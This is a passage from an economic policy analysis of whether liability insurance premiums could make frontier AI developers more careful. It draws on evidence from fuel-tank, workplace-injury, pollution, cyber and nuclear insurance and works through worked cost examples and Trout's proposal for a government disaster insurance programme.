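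### Losses larger than the company

A company has a different reason to refuse insurance against a loss larger than its total worth. Suppose the hypothetical developer is worth $300 billion and has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners can lose only $300 billion, so their expected loss is 0.1% of that, or $300 million a year. Even if an insurer offered full cover with no loading, the owners would pay $1 billion a year, of which $300 million would protect them and $700 million would protect the victims.

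A smaller policy would be an even worse deal for them. Cover of $20 billion against this catastrophe would cost at least $20 million a year. If the catastrophe happened, the victims would receive the insurer's $20 billion as well as the developer's $300 billion, and the owners would still have nothing. Insurance saves a company from bankruptcy only when the loss exceeds what the company can pay by no more than the policy's limit. The loss would have to fall between $300 billion and $320 billion with a $20 billion policy, and between $300 billion and $300.5 billion with the $500 million policy.

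The prospect of a government bailout makes cover even less attractive, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard". A developer that expects to be too important for the government to let fail may think its owners would keep something of value even after a catastrophe.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh shareholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to its filing. Its directors could cite that duty to justify buying cover that mainly benefits victims at shareholders' expense. But the law leaves the balance largely to the directors, and victims can't sue to enforce the duty.

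According to Trout, Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after a catastrophe has used up all the developer's assets. This would leave very little moral hazard, because the developer would lose everything before the insurer paid anything. For the same reason, no purely self-interested developer would buy it voluntarily.

### Who would still buy

Voluntary insurance appeals most to a young company that is worth far more than the cash it could raise in a crisis. For example, a start-up worth $5 billion might be able to raise only $300 million after an accident and face a 2% yearly chance of a $500 million claim. Without cover, the claim would bankrupt it. If its owners then lost the whole $5 billion, their expected loss would be 2% × $5 billion = $100 million a year. They would therefore pay $15 million a year for a $500 million policy, and would still buy it if the insurer added a heavy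 surcharge for poor safety practices.

But insurance would also remove much of the start-up's fear of bankruptcy. Halving the risk is worth $50 million a year to the owners if they are uninsured, but only $7.5 million, the saving in premiums, if they are insured. The policy would therefore make the start-up more careful only if its founders had been ignoring the danger or if the insurer made precautions a condition of cover. The owners would have reason to accept such conditions, because they value the policy at $85 million more than it costs.

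Voluntary insurance premiums have some influence on the largest developers only for fairly ordinary claims, up to perhaps a few hundred million dollars. Developers may buy this cover because customers ask for it and insurers can help to settle claims, but the difference in premiums is large enough to justify only precautions such as outside testing. A rich developer can carry larger losses itself until they threaten the whole company, and cover for losses beyond that point would mostly benefit other people.

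### What a ban on captives would change

If the law required cover, a developer could no longer refuse a premium just because it disagreed with the insurer about the risk. But it might be able to use a captive, an insurer that it owns, so that its premiums would stay within the company. Under Trout's proposed $2 billion minimum, Anthropic could comply by moving about 1.5% of its cash into a captive. The captive would reserve money for victims and might make managers more careful by charging each division for the risks it took. But if it relied on the company's own view of those risks, it would repeat the company's mistakes.

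Trout would therefore bar captives but allow a mutual. A developer that had to buy cover from outsiders would pay their price even if it thought the risk was negligible. Lawmakers would also have to prevent "fronting", in which an ordinary insurer issues the policy and passes the risk back to the developer's captive. They would need to cap the deductible too, or a developer could agree to one so large that the insurer would rarely pay.

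Barring captives could also make a rich developer less careful, because of moral hazard. In the earlier example, outside testing was worth $11 million to such a developer without cover, but only $6 million with cover whose premium ignored the testing. A ban would improve that developer's decisions only if outside insurers judged its risk better than it did, or set conditions it wouldn't have set for itself.

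## What premium differences have changed in other industries

Steel fuel tanks under filling stations rust and leak, and the fuel can reach drinking water. In the late 1980s the US government began requiring tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Such funds charged the same yearly fee, typically about $100 a tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or rusting steel. By the mid-1990s claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

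This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether risk-based premiums make firms safer. The evidence from other industries is weaker, and almost none of it is about companies similar to frontier AI developers.

### Leaking fuel tanks

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. In Michigan, yearly leaks fell from 6.51 per 100 sites before the switch to 2.56 after it. In Illinois, which kept its flat fee, they fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Federal rules were tightening everywhere, so leaks would probably have fallen anyway, but they fell by about 1.5 more per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. That is about 400 fewer leaks a year, which saved Michigan about $50 million in annual clean-up costs at $125,000 per leak.

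Private insurers charged much more for tanks that were likely to leak. In 2004 Zurich, a large insurer, charged $185 a year to cover a new double-walled tank and $1,850 to cover a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, with future savings discounted at 5% a year. Owners who were already buying a new tank had a good reason to choose a double-walled one.

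The premium saving was far too small to pay for replacing a whole system. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks might cost $100,000 and would cut the premium by about $3,300 a year. But old tanks have to be replaced eventually, so the owner was only deciding when to do it. Yin and colleagues estimate that replacing them a year early would cost about $2,700, mostly in interest, so a saving of $3,300 was enough to justify it.

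The premiums changed which tanks owners kept in the ground but had little effect on how many stations sold fuel. About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout the period, and the rest came from owners closing their most leak-prone sites sooner. Michigan didn't lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did. Private cover added perhaps $1,000 to $3,000 a year to a station's costs, which Yin and colleagues think was too little to close a business that had cost $100,000 or more to set up.

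Only one state made the switch, so anything else that changed in Michigan around 1995 could explain part of the result. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, which gave it more room to improve before a federal deadline for rust protection in 1998. Yin and colleagues had no records of the equipment that owners bought, so they inferred it from the age of the tanks. They wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

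Insurers could also refuse coverage instead of charging more. Of three insurers whose 1997 prices the study lists, one refused to cover unprotected steel tanks dating from 1975. Some owners may have replaced their tanks because they couldn't get a policy.

The most important limitation for AI is that the study compares two kinds of insurance, so it shows that risk-based premiums work better than a flat fee but not that insured firms are safer than uninsured ones. Many filling stations were also judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines after a leak give such firms too little reason to take care. The richest AI developers are judgment-proof only for far larger losses.

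### Injuries at work

American employers insure their workers against injury, and many pay a premium that depends partly on their own past claims, a practice called experience rating. In California, each rated employer has a premium factor, and 100% is the average for firms of its size and industry. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied 14,757 employers whose factor rose from below 100% to above it, by an average of 34 percentage points. By the third year, these employers' claim rate had fallen 8% further than that of other rated employers. For injuries that kept people off work, the difference was 11%.

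Builders responded most, with a difference of 15% by the third year. They also had the most money at stake. In 2022 the advisory rate for expected claims averaged $4.60 per $100 of wages in construction, compared with $1.56 across the state. At the construction rate, a builder with a $600,000 payroll would pay $27,600 a year, and a 34-point rise would add about $9,400.

But builders also had reasons besides premiums to keep their factor low. Some construction projects accept bids only from firms whose factor is below a set level, and a factor of 125% or more can trigger a safety inspection. Losing a contract could easily cost a builder more than $9,400. Part of the effect may therefore come from customers and inspectors using the insurers' factor as a safety score.

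The effect also varied with employer size. Over the three years it averaged 2% for the smallest third of employers, 8% for the middle third and 5% for the largest third, which had payrolls above $880,000 (which might be 15 people). Zhang and colleagues suggest that small firms can't afford much safety work, while large ones may already pay many of their own claims through high deductibles.

The study comes from the Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau of California, which publishes the premium factors and so was in effect evaluating its own system. A firm whose factor jumps has usually just had an exceptionally bad year, so its claims would probably fall afterwards even without a higher premium. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by leaving the bad year out of the comparison. They had no data on firms that insure themselves, which pay about a quarter of all workers' compensation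 benefits nationally, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Workers' Compensation* (2026).

Other studies of American employers found effects of similar size. According to WorkCompCentral, a RAND study found that losses fell by 6% to 9% among businesses that became experience-rated. *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* (2012), an early presentation of research by the same group (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury), suggests that insurers mostly wouldn't adjust small employers' premiums for claims if the law didn't require it. One $10,000 claim raised the premium by about 16% for a firm inside the compulsory system, and by about 0.5% for a firm just outside it.

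That result casts doubt on Weil's argument that competition will make insurers price risk accurately, but it may not apply to a frontier developer, because insurers assess large clients more carefully. Michigan's tank insurers did charge by risk without a law prescribing how, perhaps because a tank's age and material are easy to check.

A French case gives cleaner evidence because employers' conduct didn't cause the price change. For years the public insurance office in North Picardy failed to bill most employers for workers' strain injuries, such as bad backs and shoulders. In 2007 it started following the national rules, and the average number of cases billed to each workplace rose by about 267%. Lengagne and Afrite (2015), in *Experience Rating, Incidence of Musculoskeletal Disorders and Related Absences*, compared these workplaces with similar ones in regions that had always followed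 the rules. Between 2008 and 2009, cases fell by 15% and days off work by 14% relative to the comparison group. There was no clear further fall in cases the next year.

The French effect appeared only in industries where strain injuries are common, such as construction, food and cleaning. Lengagne and Afrite found no effect in a group that included engineering and research firms. Those firms had few strain injuries to prevent and their premiums rose by much less, so the result does not show that such firms ignore their premiums.

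Claims can also fall because employers get better at handling them. Ontario tied premiums more closely to claims in 2004, and *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) followed 21,558 firms there. Most kinds of claim became less common, but the pattern suggested that some firms were managing claims and costs. Emile Tompa told the Canadian HR Reporter, in *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?*, that the scheme seemed to have more effect on what happened after an injury than on prevention. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that puts its effort into settling complaints quietly instead of preventing harm.

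The *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries and strong evidence that penalties do so when regulators actually impose them.

### Pollution in China

Chinese authorities have promoted liability insurance for polluting firms, with less encouraging results. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared places that adopted these policies at different times and found that firms put less effort into treating polluted water after adoption. The decline was smaller where officials supervised firms strictly.

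Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, studied Shenzhen, which required electroplating and circuit-board manufacturers to buy pollution liability insurance. They compared these firms with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no such rule. Violations fell by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72%. This result may not contradict Chen and colleagues' finding, though it appears to, because only about half of the firms obeyed the rule, and those that bought insurance averaged about 0.09 more violations a year than those that didn't. Cassidy and colleagues suspect that moral hazard explains this difference.

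Cassidy and colleagues credit premium-based incentives for the overall improvement, but this doesn't easily explain why violations fell among firms that paid no premium. Those firms may have reduced violations in the hope of a better quote later, or because they expected officials to watch them more closely. If they were responding to expected scrutiny, the Shenzhen results are evidence for supervision more than for insurance.

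The two studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both found signs of moral hazard, meaning that firms take less care once they are insured. Trout calls it a "net regulatory effect" when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses more than offset moral hazard. Michigan's private insurers did better in this respect than its state fund had. In much of China, moral hazard may have outweighed insurers' prevention efforts.

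### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers base premiums on a customer's size and industry, and they require multi-factor authentication as a condition of cover. A rough calculation suggests why they require it instead of offering a discount for it. A company with $100 million in revenue that bought $10 million of cover at 0.5% of the limit, the top of the usual range, would pay $50,000 a year. A 20% discount for using the authentication would save it $10,000 a year, but the authentication would cost $24,000 a year for 500 employees at an assumed $4 each per month. The company might turn down the discount but still pay the $24,000 to keep its cover.

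It is much harder to tell whether these requirements reduced losses across the economy. An insurer's claims can fall because it turned careless customers away, without any company becoming safer. This couldn't have distorted the Michigan results in the same way, because every tank owner had to have cover and the researchers counted leaks at every site. Cyber insurance is usually optional, and many attacks never become public. Cyber insurers' profits don't settle the question either, because the insurers cap their payouts.

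### Nuclear power

Nuclear operators are the closest match to frontier developers in size and in the harm they could do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* states that a single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all nuclear liability policies in the United States. Its engineers visit plants to recommend improvements and collect information for setting premiums, according to the pool's *Engineering for Safety*. An operator with a poor inspection record could therefore pay more than one with a good one.

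The sums are small for a power station. If a reactor's premium is $1 million a year and the rating can move it by 20% in either direction, the best-rated operator pays $400,000 less than the worst-rated. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 in a day. The difference in premium is therefore worth less than half a day of output, so an operator would almost never shut down for extra repairs just to lower its premium.

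The charge that operators share for a major accident at any plant is much larger and does not depend on their own rating. An operator can owe up to $158 million per reactor, plus another 5% if that does not cover the damages. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that comes to about $15 billion, according to the NRC. A company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.5 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

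It is hard to tell how much of the nuclear industry's safety record is due to its insurer. American Nuclear Insurers describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the government regulator and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which operators set up after Three Mile Island. All three may find the same fault in the same year. The regulator can close a plant, and an operator that fixes a fault to keep its licence will also get a better insurance rating.

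The insurer may have more influence before a plant is built. In Willis Towers Watson's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview with one of the pool's engineers, the host describes the insurer's engineering review as quietly determining whether new projects go ahead. Willis Towers Watson is a broker that earns money by arranging such cover, but the claim is plausible, because a company that can't build a reactor without insurance has to satisfy the insurer, whatever the premium.

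### Comparing the ratios

The table compares the premium with the firm's revenue, and the premium differential with the cost of a precaution and with the firm's profit. Many of the inputs are assumptions:

- The filling station has revenue of $1.5 million and profit of $50,000, both assumed. In 1997 one insurer charged $3,800 a year for three unprotected tanks from 1975 and $825 for three new ones.
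- The builder has an assumed $2 million in revenue, $100,000 in profit and a $5,000 safety-training programme that would bring its premium factor back down.
- The cyber customer makes an assumed $10 million in profit.
- The reactor runs 92% of the time, which gives it revenue of about $320 million, and makes an assumed $80 million in profit.
- The hypothetical developer has $20 billion in revenue, as before, and an assumed $2 billion in profit.

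| Firm | Premium ÷ revenue | Differential ÷ cost of the precaution | Differential ÷ profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling station in Michigan | 0.25% | 1.8 to 2.0 for a double-walled tank; 1.2 for replacing old tanks a year early | 6% |
| Builder in California | 1.4% | 1.9 for safety training | 9% |
| Cyber insurance customer | 0.05% | 0.4 for multi-factor authentication | 0.1% |
| Nuclear reactor | 0.3% | 0.4 for a one-day shutdown | 0.5% |
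| Hypothetical AI developer | 0.075% | 1.9 for outside testing; 0.02 for a month's delay | 0.4% |

The filling station's premium was only about 0.25% of its revenue, yet leaks in Michigan fell by a fifth more than in the neighbouring state. A premium can therefore change what a firm does even when it is a tiny share of the firm's revenue. This counts against the critics' simplest argument, which rests only on the premium's small size relative to a developer's revenue or spending.

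Comparing the premium savings with the cost of the precaution is a better guide to whether a company will respond. A double-walled tank saved nearly twice what it cost, and owners seem to have responded. The hypothetical developer's outside testing has almost the same ratio of savings to cost, so by this measure the developer should respond too. Its ratio for a month's delay is only about one-eightieth as large. The builder's ratio is weak evidence because the cost of the training is invented.

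The developer's differential looks much smaller when compared with its profit. The owner of a filling station would surely notice a saving worth 6% of profit, and probably handles the insurance bill personally. To save the same share of its profit, the developer would need a differential of $120 million, 16 times the assumed one. A developer has specialists who handle smaller sums than that, but they usually can't decide when a model is released.

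### Whether premiums have moved large, fast-growing companies

None of these studies shows a premium changing the behaviour of a large, fast-growing company. Most of the California employers classed as "large" would ordinarily be considered small businesses. The French study included firms with up to 10,000 workers, but the average workplace in North Picardy had fewer than 40. Nuclear operators are large, but they grow slowly and the insurer's effect on them is unknown.

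The filling stations were in a shrinking industry, and 65% of the Michigan sites open in 1990 had closed permanently by 2004. Their owners were not racing competitors, and the insurers wanted them to buy better equipment sooner, not to sell less fuel.

This gap in the evidence doesn't prove that premiums fail to change what big companies do. Big companies are hard to study because they often insure themselves, which keeps them out of insurers' data, and because there are too few of them for the kind of comparison that worked in Michigan.

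### What carries over to AI

Strong authentication, restricted access to model weights and monitoring of AI agents are a lot like double-walled tanks. They are fairly cheap, and an inspector can check whether a developer uses them, so an insurer could offer discounts for them with some confidence. The example of California's builders also suggests that a small premium could have more influence if business customers or government agencies refused to buy from developers with a poor insurance rating. The rating could then cost a careless developer far more than the premium did.

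But insurers of AI developers would have far fewer accidents to learn from. Michigan had roughly 1,600 leaks a year before the switch, and engineers already knew that old bare steel was the main cause. An insurer could borrow security practices from other industries, but no other industry has claims data on tests of a model's behaviour.

Leaks were also hard to hide. Owners who failed to report a suspected leak faced fines of $11,000 a day, state inspectors looked for leaks, and buyers normally had the soil tested before they took over a site. Without similar rules for AI, developers might respond to a premium tied to past incidents mostly by recording fewer of the incidents that occur, much as some Ontario employers seem to have concentrated on managing their claims.

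The comparison fails most clearly when the developer's decision is whether to delay a model. A station owner who replaced a tank a year early lost some interest but got a new tank. A developer that holds back a model loses sales and gets nothing in return. A premium difference large enough to bring forward a tank replacement can therefore be far too small to delay a model's release.

The best evidence comes from small, frequent accidents. Trout, who thinks insurance has the most to offer against catastrophes that hurt outsiders, would object that these are mostly the wrong accidents to study, and that may be right. Of the industries here, only nuclear power faces disasters on anything like that scale, and nuclear insurers have always worked alongside a regulator that can close the plant.

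## What premium would outweigh the commercial incentives

Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. No filling station or nuclear operator has had so much to gain from moving quickly, so a premium that persuades a filling station to replace a fuel tank early may not delay an AI model. To tell whether a premium is large enough to do so, we need to compare it with what AI developers earn and what precautions would cost them.

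### What frontier developers earn and spend

Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun. By the end of October its "run rate", meaning a year's sales at the current pace, had reached about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month. The company calculates this by multiplying usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. Multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four gives only $68 billion.

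Anthropic spends nearly everything it earns. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, including $70 billion due before September 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Investors still valued it at more than $1.4 trillion when it sold shares at $83 each.

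OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported almost $70 billion at the end of September. Growth can't explain the September gap, and neither report gives its method. Mills's sources were describing "annual recurring revenue", which a company might project from its strongest recent weeks or from contracts it hasn't billed yet. Anthropic's own figures differ by $13 billion depending on the method, so a similar difference could account for much of OpenAI's gap. One of the reports may also be wrong. The comparisons below use $50 billion, the more recent figure.

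OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

The larger technology companies spend even more. Alphabet, which owns Google, spent $51.4 billion on data centres, servers and other equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. That was 121% of the cash its businesses generated, and it borrowed money and sold shares to cover the difference. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion over the whole year (S&P Global, 2026). Meta spent $34.9 billion in the same quarter and expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion this year, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI,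 spent $18.4 billion in the second quarter, $15.8 billion of it on AI (Fortune, 2026). Some of this equipment runs search engines, social networks and other companies' software, so these totals overstate what the three companies spend on frontier models.

Safety budgets are much smaller. Reti and Weil, who proposed the catastrophe bonds, estimate that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. Assuming one large developer spends $500 million, that is 0.6% of Anthropic's run rate. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research should get more or much more priority.

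### Premiums in days of sales

At $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $222 million a day. The hypothetical developer's $15 million premium would be less than two hours of Anthropic's sales. For the $2 billion of cover that Trout would require, the highest premium estimated earlier was $200 million, less than a day's sales. A $2 billion premium, the estimate for the largest amount of cover that commercial insurers could conceivably provide, would be nine days' sales, or 2.5% of a year's. For OpenAI it would be about 15 days' sales, or 4% of a year's.

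The same $2 billion premium is larger relative to Anthropic's profit, but the company could probably still pay it. Spread over the year, the premium would be $500 million a quarter, which would have taken half of Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter and nearly doubled its operating loss in the third. Anthropic's profit is small because it has chosen to spend so much on growth, and the premium would add only about 3% to the $70 billion it can find for its commitments over the coming year.

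A $2 billion premium is also four times the assumed safety budget. If doubling that budget cut the premium by more than $500 million, the developer would save money. So even a premium equal to nine days' sales could have a large effect on safety spending, if enough of the premium depended on that spending.

### Three precautions

Suppose a developer has $81 billion in yearly sales, the $2 billion policy that Trout would require, and a 2% chance each year of having to pay $5 billion in damages. It has enough money to pay whatever the insurer doesn't. It is considering three measures, each assumed to halve the risk: an outside evaluation of its models, stronger security and monitoring, and a one-month delay to its main release each year. The costs of these measures are also assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a company of this size.

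Rearranging the decision rule from the first section gives the premium saving at which a precaution breaks even:

**differential needed = direct cost + commercial cost of delay − reduction in the losses it keeps − other benefits**

The developer keeps $3 billion of any $5 billion loss, so halving the risk saves it an average of $30 million a year (1% × $3 billion). The earlier estimates suggest that a careful developer with a $2 billion policy could save between $8 million and $60 million on its premium, depending on the premium rate and the discount.

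**Outside evaluation.** Suppose independent experts test every major model for dangerous behaviour for $40 million a year, without delaying any release. Customers value the results, which brings in another $5 million of profit. The differential needed is $40 million − $30 million − $5 million = $5 million, which even the smallest likely discount would cover.

The premium's effect here is modest, though. As in the first section's example, a developer this rich would have bought the evaluation even without insurance, because halving the risk would then save it $50 million a year.

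**Stronger security and monitoring.** The developer could spend $400 million a year, about 0.5% of its sales, on protecting its models from well-funded thieves and on having a second AI system check what its agents do. It would gain a lot from this even without insurance, because a thief could sell access to a stolen model at a low price. Assume this gain is worth $200 million a year. The differential needed is then $400 million − $30 million − $200 million = $170 million, nearly three times the largest likely saving.

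But the developer doesn't have to buy the whole package. If a cheaper package worked as well, the developer would spend up to $230 million on it without a discount and up to $290 million with a $60 million discount, so the discount changes the decision only for packages that cost between those amounts. In practice, a developer would buy the most useful protections first, and a discount would encourage it to buy a few more.

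**With a one-month delay**, the developer would lose the extra sales the new model would have brought in that month, along with any customers who left for a rival. The loss would be less than its full monthly sales of $6.75 billion, because the remaining customers would go on using the existing models.

Anthropic's growth in October gives a rough idea of the extra sales. A $10 billion rise in the run rate is worth $833 million a month. Suppose the new model would bring in that much, and half would be profit after computing costs. The delay then costs $417 million. Suppose also that customers who account for 1% of sales switch to a rival for a year. They would have spent $810 million, so the developer loses another $405 million in profit. The total cost is $822 million, and the differential needed is $822 million − $30 million = $792 million.

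| Precaution | Yearly cost | Benefits apart from the premium | Differential needed | Would a saving of $8 million to $60 million be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | $40 million | $35 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Security and monitoring | $400 million | $230 million | $170 million | No |
| One-month delay | $822 million | $30 million | $792 million | No |

### Where the answers flip

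Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Differential needed | Would the premium saving be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation cuts the risk by a tenth, not by half | $29 million | No; an accurate premium would fall by only $4 million to $6 million |
| The evaluators need a week with the finished model before its release | $197 million | No |
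| Security and monitoring cost $250 million | $20 million | Only with a fairly large discount |
| The new model brings in a third as much, and no customers leave during the delay | $109 million | No |
| Customers who account for 5% of sales leave for two years during the delay | $4.4 billion | No |

The result for the evaluation depends on how good the testing is, and even more on whether it causes a delay. Weaker testing saves the developer less on the losses it keeps and earns a smaller discount from an accurate insurer. If the cost of a delay builds up evenly, each day costs about $27 million, so a week costs almost five times as much as a year of testing. Insurers who want more testing would do well to ask for tests that can run while the developer is still working on the model.

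By the same arithmetic, a $60 million discount plus the $30 million reduction in the losses the developer bears itself would pay for a delay of just over three days. That would help only if three days were long enough to find and fix a serious problem.

The month's delay fails even under the favourable assumptions, which leave the developer needing $109 million. A bigger policy could change that. The 30% discount assumed earlier would be worth $600 million on a $20 billion policy, enough for the $109 million case but not for the original $792 million. (With so much cover, the developer would keep none of the $5 billion loss, so both figures would rise by $30 million.)

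A fall in the company's value may be a larger obstacle than lost sales. A company worth $1.4 trillion loses $1.4 billion if a delay lowers its value by 0.1%. Share prices often move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason, so executives couldn't easily tell whether a delay had caused such a loss. But if they believe that the first developer to build much more powerful AI will win most of the market, they will expect a delay to lower the company's value. An executive who thinks a month's delay would lower it by 1% would want $14 billion to accept the delay, far more than any premium discussed so far.

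### A premium equal to the expected harm

The premium could in principle be much larger, because the harm that society faces could be much larger than any insurance policy. Assume that a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. A premium equal to the expected harm would be

**1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year**

That is about 12% of Anthropic's annual sales and 20% of OpenAI's. If a month's delay halved the risk, the developer would save $5 billion a year, over six times the $792 million needed. That saving would be enough even if 5% of customers left for two years.

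This result depends on the assumed 1% yearly chance. If the chance were 0.1%, halving it would save $500 million and the developer wouldn't delay. The developer would break even at about 0.16%. Experts' estimates of such risks differ by far more than a factor of ten, so anyone who set the premium would effectively be deciding whether developers should wait.

Only a government could charge this much. An insurer that promised to pay $1 trillion couldn't do so, and competition would push its premium down towards what its owners stood to lose. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and testing. For disasters that threaten a whole society, they look to other arrangements, including government backstops.

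A government could also charge for harm that courts would leave out. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Courts would be unlikely to make the developer pay for the whole slowdown. If we assume such a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that covered the direct damage would charge at least $1 billion a year. If the slowdown cost $3 trillion, a government could add another $30 billion a year.

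Such a charge would really be a Pigouvian tax, which makes someone pay for the harm they impose on others. It can work even if the government never pays a claim. This matters because, as Trout points out, compensation couldn't be the purpose of a charge for a disaster that killed everyone.

The charge would still have to depend on the developer's behaviour. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta faced a bill of about the same size, a $10 billion settlement over young people's safety on its platforms, which cut its operating income from $22.9 billion to $13 billion, according to Gerut. In the same results, Meta raised the lower end of its capital spending forecast by $5 billion, and its shares rose by more than 5%. Building fewer data centres wouldn't have reduced the settlement, so Meta had no reason to build fewer. A flat $10 billion premium could have just as little effect on a developer that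 could afford it.

### Trout's plan for a government insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) sets out how a government might calculate the charge. Any developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join an "AI Disaster Insurance Program" and pay a fee for each training run. The government would cover the developer's liability for disasters that private insurers can't cover. The fee would depend on "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it.

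A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. It would survey experts, including the developers, every year or so to estimate how likely those disasters are. Trout doubts that officials could find out what developers know by inspecting them, and thinks paying them for honest answers would be cheaper.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose the agency asks whether a certain disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening. The experts predict that 25% of the group will say yes, but 40% do, so those who said yes earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

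Developers would have a reason to play down the risk, because a low estimate would reduce their fees. Trout suggests either making the bonuses very large or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The second approach could tempt developers to exaggerate the risk to raise their rivals' fees. Trout would therefore make sure most of the experts were independent, and would fine anyone who colluded.

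Even if everyone is honest, the survey measures only what experts believe. A group with no experience of AI catastrophes could agree on a figure ten times too high or too low, and the flip point at 0.16% shows how much such an error could matter. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

It isn't clear how well the fee would reward care. Trout criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear operators for similar protection. The government set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed amount, so operators could lower it only by building a smaller plant. A fee based mainly on computing power would have the same weakness. Trout wants fees to reflect each developer's risk, but the sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model of a given size and doesn't mention the developer's precautions. The agency would need to ask about those as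 well.

The timing of the fee also matters. A fee for each training run would discourage a developer from starting one, but once the developer had paid, delaying the model's release wouldn't recover any of the money. To encourage a delay, the government would have to refund part of the fee if the developer spent longer on testing, or charge a second fee at release.

Trout would use the money to help pay for safety research, through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add the most to projects with many supporters. In the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. The government adds nothing if a single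 developer gives the whole $5 million. This favours research that benefits the whole industry.

Trout prefers this plan to Weil's punitive damages for near misses. A developer facing a small chance of an enormous court award might consider lawyers a safer investment than safety research. A fee for each training run would give the developer a clearer and more predictable reason to reduce the risk, provided the government could measure it.

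### Whether more liability would mean more care

A larger charge won't necessarily make developers more careful. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the law should make insurance compulsory and cap a developer's liability for a catastrophe well above what the company could pay. Trout thinks raising the cap far above about $200 billion probably wouldn't lead to more care and would "simply lower activity levels".

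Trout's reason is that spending on safety against rare, extreme losses doesn't rise much as the potential loss grows. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the only precaution that would help costs $800 million a year and halves the risk. With liability capped at $200 billion, the precaution saves the developer an average of 0.5% × $200 billion = $1 billion a year, so the developer takes it. Raising the cap to $1 trillion increases that saving to $5 billion, but the developer has already taken the precaution. Its remaining expected liability rises from $1 billion to $5 billion a year, which it can reduce only by training fewer models or leaving the business.

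The argument assumes that developers run out of useful precautions. That may be true of safety techniques, but a developer can always spend longer on testing. If halving the risk took a six-month delay, the delay would cost about $4.9 billion at the earlier monthly rate. Halving the risk would be worth only $1 billion to the developer under the $200 billion cap, but $5 billion under the $1 trillion cap, just enough to cover the delay. Research could also produce new precautions, and Trout's other plan would use developers' fees to pay for that research.

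Trout offers the $200 billion as an example and gives no data for it. The figure might be about right for precautions that developers already know how to take, but too low for long delays or expensive research.

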